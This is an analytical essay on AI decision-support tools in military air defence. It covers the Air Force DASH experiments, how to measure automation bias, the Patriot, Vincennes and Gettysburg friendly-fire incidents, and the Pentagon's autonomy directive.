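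That is about 300 options per problem. At ten seconds each, a battle manager would need 50 minutes to look through them, which is longer than planning by hand takes. The extra options help only if the software can rank the good ones near the top, and a count of options does not measure that.

Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that runs the programme, gave a more cautious account of DASH 2 in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He reported that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, which is about 400 times faster per option. But not all of the tools' plans were viable, and the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

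Claude's account does not necessarily contradict the official one, since the human plans may have contained just as many mistakes. But subtle mistakes reduce the benefit of speed because someone has to find them. If an expert needed one minute to check each plan, the ten machine-made plans would take just over ten minutes to produce and check. The software would then produce checked plans about five times as fast as people produced unchecked ones, down from 400 times as fast without checking.

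Claude attributes the mistakes partly to the developers having only two weeks to build their tools, and expects a longer project to do better. Claude also concludes that people will have to check the options and make the decisions for the foreseeable future.

### The 97% result

DASH 3, which produced the most impressive figures, gave crews from the United States, Canada and Britain problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people.

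The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, and choosing the best tool after seeing the scores tends to exaggerate how good it is. If all seven software teams had built tools that were right 90% of the time, and the judges had assessed 30 options from each, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one tool scored 97% or better by luck. The Air Force has not published the number of options behind its figure, so the size of this effect is unknown. A fairer test would choose the best tool on one set of problems and then measure it on another.

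In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several other reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and pressed them to solve problems across air, sea, space and cyberspace within an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

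People and software had the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Many people forgot or misremembered details under pressure. The company that made the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. The test therefore compared software that had well-prepared data with people who had to remember unfamiliar data. In a real headquarters, crews would know their own weapons better, but somebody would have to maintain the software's data as the situation changed.

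The results also provide little evidence about the kind of mistake that Claude described. The simulator could not fully represent weather in any of the 2025 events, so staff announced effects such as closed airfields themselves. A tool might score 97% in these conditions and still choose sensors that cannot see through cloud.

According to Ohlund, none of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the programme's model for producing a plan that crews can carry out. An option judged "viable and tactically valid" can still have a much higher expected loss than another valid option. The RAID experiments were a stronger test of plan quality because commanders had to carry out their plans against an enemy who fought back.

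### Joining the tools together

The six companies and one military team at MASH built tools for all three steps. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed results from one company's tool to the next. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that, according to one air battle manager, a task had taken a team up to an hour the week before, and the team could now finish five or six in that time.

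During that week, the crews were learning the tools while the developers, sitting directly behind them, kept changing the software in response to their comments. The organisers saw a marked rise in the number and quality of courses of action during the second week, but the learning and the software changes make it hard to attribute that rise to the tools alone. Ohlund told reporters that the data analysis was still under way and gave only early trends, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

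Errors can also accumulate when tools are joined. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and any mistake spoils the final plan, about 73% of the plans will be sound, assuming the mistakes are independent. A later tool might catch some of these mistakes, or it might make a wrong choice look more convincing by building a detailed plan around it. To find out which, the organisers would have to check the result of each step as well as the finished plan.

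The next DASH event, in July 2026, compared runs with and without the companies' tools, and crews could see performance measures as they worked. Henley's account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed, number of options or validity. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. To judge options for such problems, judges would need to agree in advance on the possible enemy plans and the losses under each one.

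### How to measure automation bias

One initially sceptical DASH 3 participant came to trust the tools after seeing that some of their answers were "about 80% solutions". More trust is an improvement only if people still notice what such answers lack. Automation bias can lead them to act on a wrong recommendation or to overlook a danger because the software gave no warning.

To measure it, researchers have to know what people do when the advice is wrong. They can give one group an aid that makes planned mistakes and give a second group the same cases with no aid. The second group is necessary because software may fail on exactly the cases that people also find hard. The size of the bias is:

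Automation bias = P(error | wrong advice) − P(error | no advice)

Suppose operators at the air base have to identify a series of aircraft. These figures are invented.

| Share of correct decisions | When the advice is right (90% of cases) | When the advice is wrong (10% of cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators without the aid | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Operators with the aid | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |

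Wrong advice from the aid raises the operators' error rate from 20% to 60%, an automation bias of 40 percentage points. Reporting only average accuracy would hide this effect and make the aid look successful, because the aid raises the average by almost ten points. If the operators kept reacting the same way, they would do worse with the aid than without it once its accuracy fell below about 73%. An enemy who learned to fool the software could cause such a fall.

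An effect this large would be fairly easy to detect, with about 20 independent decisions made on wrong advice and 20 on the same cases without advice. Detecting a bias of 10 points would take about 290 of each. If a tool is wrong only 3% of the time, researchers would have to observe nearly 10,000 ordinary decisions to see 290 mistakes, so in practice they have to plant mistakes, but not so many that participants become unusually suspicious.

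The experiments with RAID, CADET and DASH provide evidence about how good the software's advice was and how much time it saved, but hardly any about how well people protect themselves from its mistakes. RAID's commanders had to follow the software's general advice, CADET's judges graded finished plans, and the published DASH results do not show how often crews accepted a bad option.

### Bias or reasonable reliance?

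Even a high rate of acceptance does not prove automation bias, because good advice should change people's decisions. Suppose one aircraft in ten near the air base is an attacker and the rest are harmless. A simple aid labels 90% of the attackers and 10% of the harmless aircraft "attacker". When that label appears, the probability of attack is:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.50

With the losses used earlier for choosing between these two hypotheses, engaging is best only when the probability of an attacker is above 66%, so the operator should take passive measures. The operator would be relying on the label too much by firing because of it alone, or too little by ignoring it. If the operator also had independent evidence that was twice as likely to come from an attacker as from a non-attacker, the probability would rise to 67%, just enough to justify engaging.

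Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, helps researchers tell whether an aid makes people better at recognising attackers or merely quicker to fire. It uses the hit rate H, the share of attackers at which they fire, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless aircraft at which they fire:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means people distinguish the two kinds of aircraft better, and a lower c means they are more willing to fire.

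Suppose operators without an aid fire at 80% of attackers and 20% of harmless aircraft. When the aid recommends firing at all these same aircraft, they fire at 95% of the attackers and 50% of the harmless aircraft. The recommendation makes them much readier to fire (c falls from 0 to −0.82) but doesn't help them tell attackers from harmless aircraft (d′ barely changes, from 1.68 to 1.64).

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a presentation for an MIT course, applies the theory to Patriot crews who put the system in automatic mode even though their displays sometimes showed false targets. Bertuccelli would have expected the crews to lose trust in the system or demand stronger evidence before firing. They may have misunderstood how the system performed, or thought that missing a missile was far worse than hitting a friendly aircraft.

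Bertuccelli roughly estimates that missing a missile would cause thousands of deaths and shooting down a friendly aircraft fewer than ten. If the numbers are 1,000 and 10, and the crew can only fire or hold fire, firing leads to fewer expected deaths whenever the probability of a real missile is above about 1%. A crew that accepted these figures could leave the system in automatic mode even if it knew that most alarms were false. Researchers could test this by telling crews the true false-alarm rate and seeing whether they changed mode.

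But crews may have time to check. Bertuccelli puts the flight time of one Iraqi missile at three to four minutes, and gives 10 to 60 seconds for an officer to verify the launch, the predicted impact point and the target's identity. Detecting the missile and preparing the launcher take about 40 seconds more. If that leaves enough time for the interceptor to reach the missile, checking adds little risk and could save a friendly aircrew. A crew that had time to check but didn't, because the machine was usually right, would be showing automation bias.

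## The record in combat: Patriot, Aegis and the Iran war

In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, and investigators later worked out much of what the software, the crews and the equipment had each contributed. Such investigations are the most detailed public evidence of how air defence systems perform in war. But Patriot and Aegis, the two systems with the best-known failures, do not appear to use the method a designer would choose for weighing enemy plans.

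Patriot sorts tracks at least partly by rules. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on one of the shootdowns, describes how the system recognises anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The software compares a track with several criteria, including its flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. Such a rule labels the same behaviour the same way whether the enemy has hundreds of these missiles or none, whereas a Bayesian calculation would use a different prior in each case.

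The published accounts of Aegis are less specific. They describe track labels such as "unknown" and "friendly", and faults in the equipment that supplies information for those labels, but they do not explain how the software chooses a label or mention probabilities for enemy plans. The combat record of both systems is therefore mainly evidence about identification and how people supervise software. It provides almost no test of networks that model an enemy's intent, or of rankings by expected loss.

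### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning to Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew of the second, ZG710, completed their checks and noted that the identification friend or foe (IFF) switches were in the right positions. They then began descending towards Ali Al Salem air base at the speed and altitude required by procedure.

A US Patriot battery was watching the same airspace for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its software classified the descending Tornado as an incoming anti-radiation missile, and the jet did not answer the battery's IFF interrogation. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Believing a missile was heading for their radar, they fired in self-defence and killed both men in the jet.

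According to McCarthy's summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings, the designers had made Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles very broad so that it could recognise many types from around the world. ZG710's descent met those criteria. The board concluded that they should have more closely matched the threats known to be in Iraq.

The board also deduced that the Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because it lost power, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. A valid reply in Mode 4, the encrypted mode, would have prevented the misclassification. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The board thought this made a mistake more likely. But if the Tornado's whole IFF had lost power, it could not have replied in either mode.

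The crew had few other ways to find out what the aircraft was. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery. They also did not have the full picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not covered false alarms.

According to the board, the software might have reclassified the track if the crew had waited. Waiting for a second look would then have been very valuable, but only if the crew could have survived the delay had the missile been real. The board found no fault with the soldiers. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check on every aircraft after take-off, which would detect a transponder that wasn't responding before anyone mistook the aircraft for a threat.

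### The F/A-18

Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a tactical ballistic missile, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study by the Army Research Laboratory. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around the people who will use it.)

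Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and information about it did not reach the crews' training or procedures. Users continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with ballistic missiles.

That belief amounts to a zero likelihood that the system will label a friendly aircraft a "ballistic missile". If that were true, any object with the label would be a missile, however rare missiles are. But if the system mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000, the crew also needs to know how many friendly aircraft are flying. By keeping the test results from the crews, the Army withheld the error rate, the figure they most needed to judge the alarm.

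American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Because the sample is small, these figures are consistent with a true rate of friendly fire anywhere from about 2% to 52%, assuming every engagement carried the same independent risk of a mistake.

Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Designers had automated functions without working out what operators would still have to do or whether people could do it. The Army then trained crews in fixed drills and often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Hawley concludes that these conditions led to automation bias among the crews. The inquiries support this interpretation, but they cannot measure the bias because they had no unaided crews for comparison.

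After the shootdowns, some units kept their launchers on standby so that Patriot could not fire automatically. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, describes a setting the Army later added, called Weapon Safe, which had the same effect without the drawbacks of standby. It prevents Patriot from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. Hawley warns, however, that poorly trained operators can still make a heavily automated system fully automatic in practice.

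### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign and judged its defence against missiles a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the ninth was probably successful too.

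These results are good, but they do not prove that Patriot was nearly perfect. A system that succeeded 72% of the time would have about a one in 20 chance of nine successes in a row. The Iraqi missiles were also easier to intercept because they were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of the 1991 war, did not break up in flight, although their short range made interception harder.

During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. If the software had raised a false alarm on one sortie in 1,000, it would have produced 41 false alarms and at most nine true ones. At least 82% of its alarms would have been false, even though it was right about roughly 99.9% of friendly flights.

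| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | Largest possible share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 sorties | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 8.2 | 52% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 82% |
| 1 in 450,000 | 0.09 | 99% |

The third row matches the two friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down. The same events can be described as one mistake in 20,500 sorties, which looks excellent, or as two mistakes in 11 engagements, which looks terrible. A planner estimating the risk to a pilot on a single sortie needs the first figure, while a Patriot crew responding to an alarm needs something closer to the second.

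Even the first figure is only a rough guide, because many of the sorties never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. About 60 batteries were deployed, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If every battery had observed every flight, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. An error rate of one in a million would then have produced two or three false alarms.

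The right amount of automation depends on the same ratio. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and the software had recognised all of them, about 96% of the alarms would have been real at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. The Board accepted that a largely automatic Patriot would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but criticised operating it the same way in a war with few missiles and many aircraft.

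The best choice also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. With the losses from the air base example, engaging is best only when the probability of attack is above 66%. With nine real missiles, an alarm would meet that threshold only if the software raised no more than about one false alarm per 9,000 sorties. Bertuccelli's estimate of the deaths from a missed missile is much higher. With that estimate, firing would be better than holding fire even at one false alarm per 46 sorties, if the crew had no time to check.

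The Board also found that Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and the airborne warning aircraft did not reliably share tracks, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery because he mistook it for an enemy missile system. The Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, better links between systems and more control for Patriot's operators.

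### USS Vincennes

Giving operators more control helps only if they read the information correctly. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with the data Aegis had recorded. The airliner had been climbing steadily and sending a civil IFF code. But some of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14s. The captain had less than four minutes to decide, and the aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

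Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and a fixation on the expected attack may have led the crew to distort the data without realising it. A captain who relied only on the system's information might not have fired. But in the Tornado case, the software mislabelled the aircraft and the crew accepted the label. So a general rule to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would have prevented at most one of these accidents.

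The designers may still bear some of the blame, even though the data were accurate. The crew needed to see at a glance whether the airliner was climbing or descending, and a display can make that hard even when every number on it is right.

### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired on two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea. The ship was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's group, which Yemen's Houthi movement was attacking. According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, Gettysburg was the first ship of its class to complete a modernisation that included major upgrades to its air defences.

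Gettysburg and the carrier had practised together very little. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of tankers had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It took no part in planning that evening's air strikes on Yemen, and its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

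The equipment had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the IFF faults identified in the investigation, including out-of-date returns and a failure to match IFF replies with tracks from the group's shared sensor network. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was also unreliable. Marine Corps Times reports that it went down at about 6 p.m., an hour after the strikes launched, and stayed down until just after 9 p.m.

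The Houthis responded sooner than the group had expected, so commanders ordered some of the strike aircraft to help defend the ships. The captain of Gettysburg was surprised by the change and called superiors to express concern. When the jets finally headed back to the carrier, several things went wrong at once:

- A new watch was taking over in Gettysburg's combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The new operators did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025).
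- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting.
- The radar on the group's airborne warning aircraft had developed a fault.
- Observers on the ship thought that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

The returning jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the watch team believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles. At about 11:25 p.m. UTC, Gettysburg fired the first of two SM-2 missiles. The crew of the leading jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile chased another jet, whose pilot accelerated, and passed about one or two plane-lengths behind it before falling into the sea. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

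The carrier group's staff got its first sign of the mistake from its military lawyer, who noticed friendly markings on a track that the system had shown as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Marine Corps Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people also ignored or failed to hear calls to cease fire. Both missiles were launched within about a minute, so only an almost immediate order could have stopped the second.

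### Equipment, training or the captain?

Investigators placed most of the blame on the captain, Justin Hodges. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their judgement that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". Hodges understood the situation poorly, and the watch team could not correct him. The Navy had already removed him in January 2025.

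The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. "Forceful backup" means subordinates speak up firmly when they think a superior is making a mistake. The summary does not mention the equipment.

The equipment also mattered, however. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the event, but it also reports the IFF and radar faults that helped make the jets appear as unknown. A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF problem involved software and affected ships beyond the cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

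The faults alone do not explain the decision to fire. The crew believed that every friendly jet was back on the carrier, and this would have misled them even if they had known to disregard the IFF silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they gave an unknown track only a 5% chance of being friendly. If they disregarded the silence, the probability of an enemy would still be 95%. If they had instead expected returning jets and put the chance of a friendly aircraft at 90%, the probability of an enemy would have been only 10%. An accurate list of the aircraft still in the air could have mattered as much as a working IFF system.

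Investigators found that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This resembles automation bias, but the evidence is less direct than in the Patriot cases. Patriot's software had labelled the Tornado a missile, whereas the screens on Gettysburg showed "unknown" tracks, and published accounts do not establish whether a person or the software first labelled them missiles. The crew may have mistakenly trusted the system when it showed no friendly reply, although one should have appeared.

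Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some responsibility for failing to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its limited proficiency. Several of the problems had been visible for weeks. A decision aid could also track such problems, giving less weight to a missing IFF reply after each fault and warning the next watch at handover, so the crew would not have to remember to pass the information on.

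### Kuwait, March 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely, Emarat Al Youm's *سي بي إس تكشف قصة طيار أميركي أسقط مرتين في حرب إيران* (2026) reports. One of the pilots was shot down again about a month later by an Iranian missile, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026).

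These accounts do not name the weapon that hit the F-15Es, and "air defences" can mean missile batteries, guns or fighter aircraft. They also do not establish whether software misidentified the F-15Es, whether IFF failed, or who gave the order to fire. The incident is good evidence that friendly fire remains a danger in a modern coalition war, but it tells us nothing about decision-support software until investigators publish more. The same applies to the American F-16 that another American aircraft shot down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, an incident still under investigation.

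In the deadliest attack on American troops in the war, an Iranian drone evaded US defenses and hit a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March, killing six soldiers and wounding dozens. Investigators identified it as a jet-powered Shahed, a one-way attack drone, according to ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026).

The Army's report, which journalists obtained in December, found that no radar "or other defensive measures" had detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded. The Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that the soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. and that troops took off their helmets and other protective gear after the port's loudspeaker announced an "all clear" at about 9:38. The drone came through the roof about 20 minutes later.

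Software that ranks responses to tracks could not have helped against this drone, because there was no track. Better ranking could have helped only if the defenders had also had a sensor that could detect the drone, or had been more cautious about the lack of a detection.

The value of a quiet radar screen as evidence of safety depends on how well the sensors detect the expected weapon. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a drone is coming. If the sensors would detect it 90% of the time, a quiet screen lowers that chance to about 1%. If they would detect it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. Suppose also that leaving the bunkers during an attack would cause a loss of 100 units, while staying in them would lose 5 units of work whether or not a drone comes. Leaving is then the better choice only if the chance of an attack is below 5%, so a quiet screen would justify an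 all clear with the good sensors but not with the poor ones.

These numbers are invented. The published accounts do not explain who decided on the all clear or what information they used, and the decision may have had nothing to do with software.

Whether the port had suitable defences is also in dispute. The Army concluded that "every effort" had been made to prevent deaths, and that all American installations in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones. Officers told the Associated Press that the generals in charge went ahead with the move to the port knowing that it lacked defences against drones. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the Army's report, because more than 50 of its nearly 400 pages are completely blank, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian drone evaded US detection systems in deadly attack in Kuwait* reported that the technical details of how the drone got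 through would not be shared.

### An AI tool that "saved a lot of aircraft"

On 12 May 2026, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the previous 60 days (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). Epic Fury is the American name for the operation against Iran.

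The tool warns the crews of large drones and piloted aircraft about Iranian threats. Much of the relevant intelligence is Top Secret, but the crews receive information at the lower Secret level. People used to take 20 to 30 minutes to convert the intelligence and deliver it to a cockpit or ground control station. According to Conley, a team of nine used AI "bots" to do this in two to three seconds, with humans on the loop.

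The time saved could plausibly save aircraft. At 300 km/h, a drone flies 100 to 150 km in 20 to 30 minutes, far enough to enter a missile launcher's range before the warning arrives, but only 250 metres in three seconds. The tool speeds up the reports that a crew or a decision aid would use, but nothing in Conley's description suggests that it estimates enemy plans or ranks responses. Even solid proof of its success would therefore be evidence for faster delivery of intelligence, not for automated ranking.

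The number of aircraft saved is harder to support. Conley said that the command had data indicating the savings, but Seck's article includes no figures from that data. By the time of the hearing, Iranian fire had brought down two American aircraft over Iran, an F-15E and an A-10. The tool may have helped keep losses that low, but so may weak Iranian defences, effective attacks on Iranian launchers or cautious routes.

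Counting warnings would not be enough either. Suppose crews received 200 warnings and changed course each time, and each aircraft would have had a 1% chance of being shot down if it had stayed on course. The tool would have saved two aircraft on average, or one if the crews would have avoided half of those threats without it.

To make a convincing estimate, the command would need to record when each warning arrived, what the crew did and whether a working launcher was there. It could then compare those flights with similar ones whose crews got the information late. The tool was in use from the first day of the operation, so there is no earlier period of the war without it to use as a comparison. Conley's testimony is reasonable evidence that the tool worked quickly and that commanders valued it, but weak evidence of how many aircraft the tool saved.

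### Successes that leave no record

Conley's claim is unusual because successful defences rarely receive much public analysis. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes an official as saying that the Truman group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the Gettysburg incident. It gives no other details of those four interceptions, whereas the investigation of the mistake runs to 152 pages.

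The successful interceptions may have involved the same faulty IFF, tired watch teams and unreliable data links, in which case crews could often succeed despite these faults. Or crews may have succeeded only when the equipment worked, which would make the faults look much more dangerous. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer to the truth without comparable accounts of the successes.

Investigations begin when something has gone badly wrong, so the public record contains a far larger share of failures than the fighting did. Marine Corps Times reported that Houthi forces tried to attack American naval units more than 200 times between October 2023 and the shootdown. That figure cannot be the denominator for an error rate, because it is not a count of the tracks the ships assessed, the friendly aircraft that flew past or the recommendations Aegis made.

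Selection also distorts the search for causes. Suppose investigators find an IFF fault in three of four friendly-fire incidents. If IFF was also faulty on three out of four nights without an incident, the finding would not be evidence that faults raise the risk. To estimate how much they do, researchers need to know how often faults occurred when there was no friendly fire.

A single investigation can still establish a cause if it shows how one event led to another. The RAF board found that the Tornado's IFF had failed and concluded that a valid Mode 4 reply would have stopped the software from classifying the jet as a missile. This is strong evidence that the fault contributed to the shootdown that night.

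The record also lacks correct decisions to hold fire. If a Patriot operator in 2003 recognised a false alarm and stopped the engagement, there was no wreckage to investigate. The two shootdowns therefore give only a minimum for the number of false alarms. Two false alarms that both led to firing would suggest reliable software and poor supervision, while 50 false alarms, of which crews caught 48, would suggest the reverse.

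Near misses usually stay out of the public record in the same way. Gettysburg's targeting of a third jet became public only because the ship had already shot one down. Anyone counting friendly-fire incidents across the years will also have to search for two terms. Toropin reports that on 6 December 2026 the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that the department would replace "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting".

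Air forces could fill many of these gaps with data they may already hold. For each track, they would need the software's label and recommendation, the state of the sensors, the operator's action and, once known, the object's true identity. Such a log would show how often operators overruled the software and how often they were right. Even a summary without locations or weapon details would let outsiders calculate a false-alarm rate, which neither the Defense Science Board's public summary nor the published findings on Gettysburg provide.

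## Rules and arguments about who decides to act

The time available limits how much a person can contribute to a decision to fire. A missile 100 km away, flying at 2,000 metres a second, arrives in 50 seconds. If twenty arrive together and one operator has to approve each shot, the operator has 2.5 seconds per missile:

Time per decision = distance / (speed × number of threats)

An aircraft 50 km away, flying at 300 metres a second, takes 167 seconds to arrive, and the operator can spend all of that time on one decision.

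The real limits are tighter because interceptors take time to reach their targets. If the base must fire before the missiles come within 40 km, the operator has 30 seconds, or 1.5 seconds per missile. If the base must fire at the aircraft before it comes within 20 km, the operator still has 100 seconds.

Extra operators help only if one check fits into the time available. If a check takes 10 seconds, each operator can make three in 30 seconds, so seven operators could cover the twenty missiles. If a check takes 40 seconds, no number of operators would be enough. Bertuccelli estimated that a Patriot officer's checks take 10 to 60 seconds, so either case is possible.

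One rule therefore cannot suit both attacks. Most of the missiles could get through if a person had to approve every shot. But if the system could fire at anything it labelled hostile, the crew would lose the 100 seconds in which they might discover that the aircraft was an airliner.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Department of Defense first issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

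The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A system must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Its controls must show its status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

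The directive sets no numerical safety standard. Its aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the system still does its job, and it does not require designers to remove all risk by building a system that never fires.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A defensive system can skip this approval if an operator supervises it, it targets equipment, and it protects a base, ship or other platform with people on it from "time-critical or saturation attacks". It still needs testing, operator training and a legal review, and officials must document that it qualifies. Commanders need the senior officials' approval to use it in any other way.

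Twenty missiles heading for a base clearly fit the exemption. A lone aircraft 167 seconds away fits less well, but the directive sets no threshold for the number of threats or the time available.

An operator can also save time by approving a group of targets at once. Under the directive, a system is still semi-autonomous if it engages a specific group that the operator has selected, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. Selecting a general type, such as one model of aircraft, is not enough. An operator who selected the salvo of twenty missiles could therefore make one decision in 30 seconds instead of twenty decisions in 1.5 seconds each. But a friendly jet near the missiles' path might be included in the group, and nobody would check its track separately.

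The Pentagon has described its policy as stricter than this. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports the Pentagon's position that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive. If "in the loop" means that the operator approves each action, operator-supervised systems do not fit that description.

### The text in force in December 2026

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 text. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement since, so that text is probably still in force.

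A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to warn that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire. He also asked whether enemies might trick American systems into causing an accident so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces.

If the enemy would gain from the defender engaging a harmless aircraft, the defender should include the resulting damage in the loss assigned to that mistake. At the air base, a moderate increase in that loss was enough to rank passive measures above engaging.

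### Software that only recommends

The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that helps an operator find and prioritise targets. The directive therefore seems to cover a decision aid only if the aid is part of a weapon.

The directive would probably apply to the air base's ranking software if it were built into a launcher's fire control, but probably not if it ran on a separate staff computer and an officer passed its advice to the launcher crew by telephone. Bad advice could lead to the same mistaken shot either way. Gallego specifically asks in his letter how the update will prevent friendly fire that results from the recommendations of AI decision-support systems.

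*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes a wider definition of autonomous weapons. It argues that people still think of these weapons as drones and munitions, although the software that commands them may select the target. The definition would cover any such software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would close part of the gap, but it would still exclude software that only makes recommendations.

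NOTUS reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the process includes "appropriate levels of human judgment". This goes further by covering planning aids, but like the directive, the bill does not explain what that judgement would consist of.

Roux and van Vuuren reported in 2007 that South Africa required operators to send every engagement order by hand. This rule is simpler, and it works the same way whether the advice comes from software inside the launcher or from a separate computer. Its weakness is that an operator facing the salvo would have 1.5 seconds for each order.

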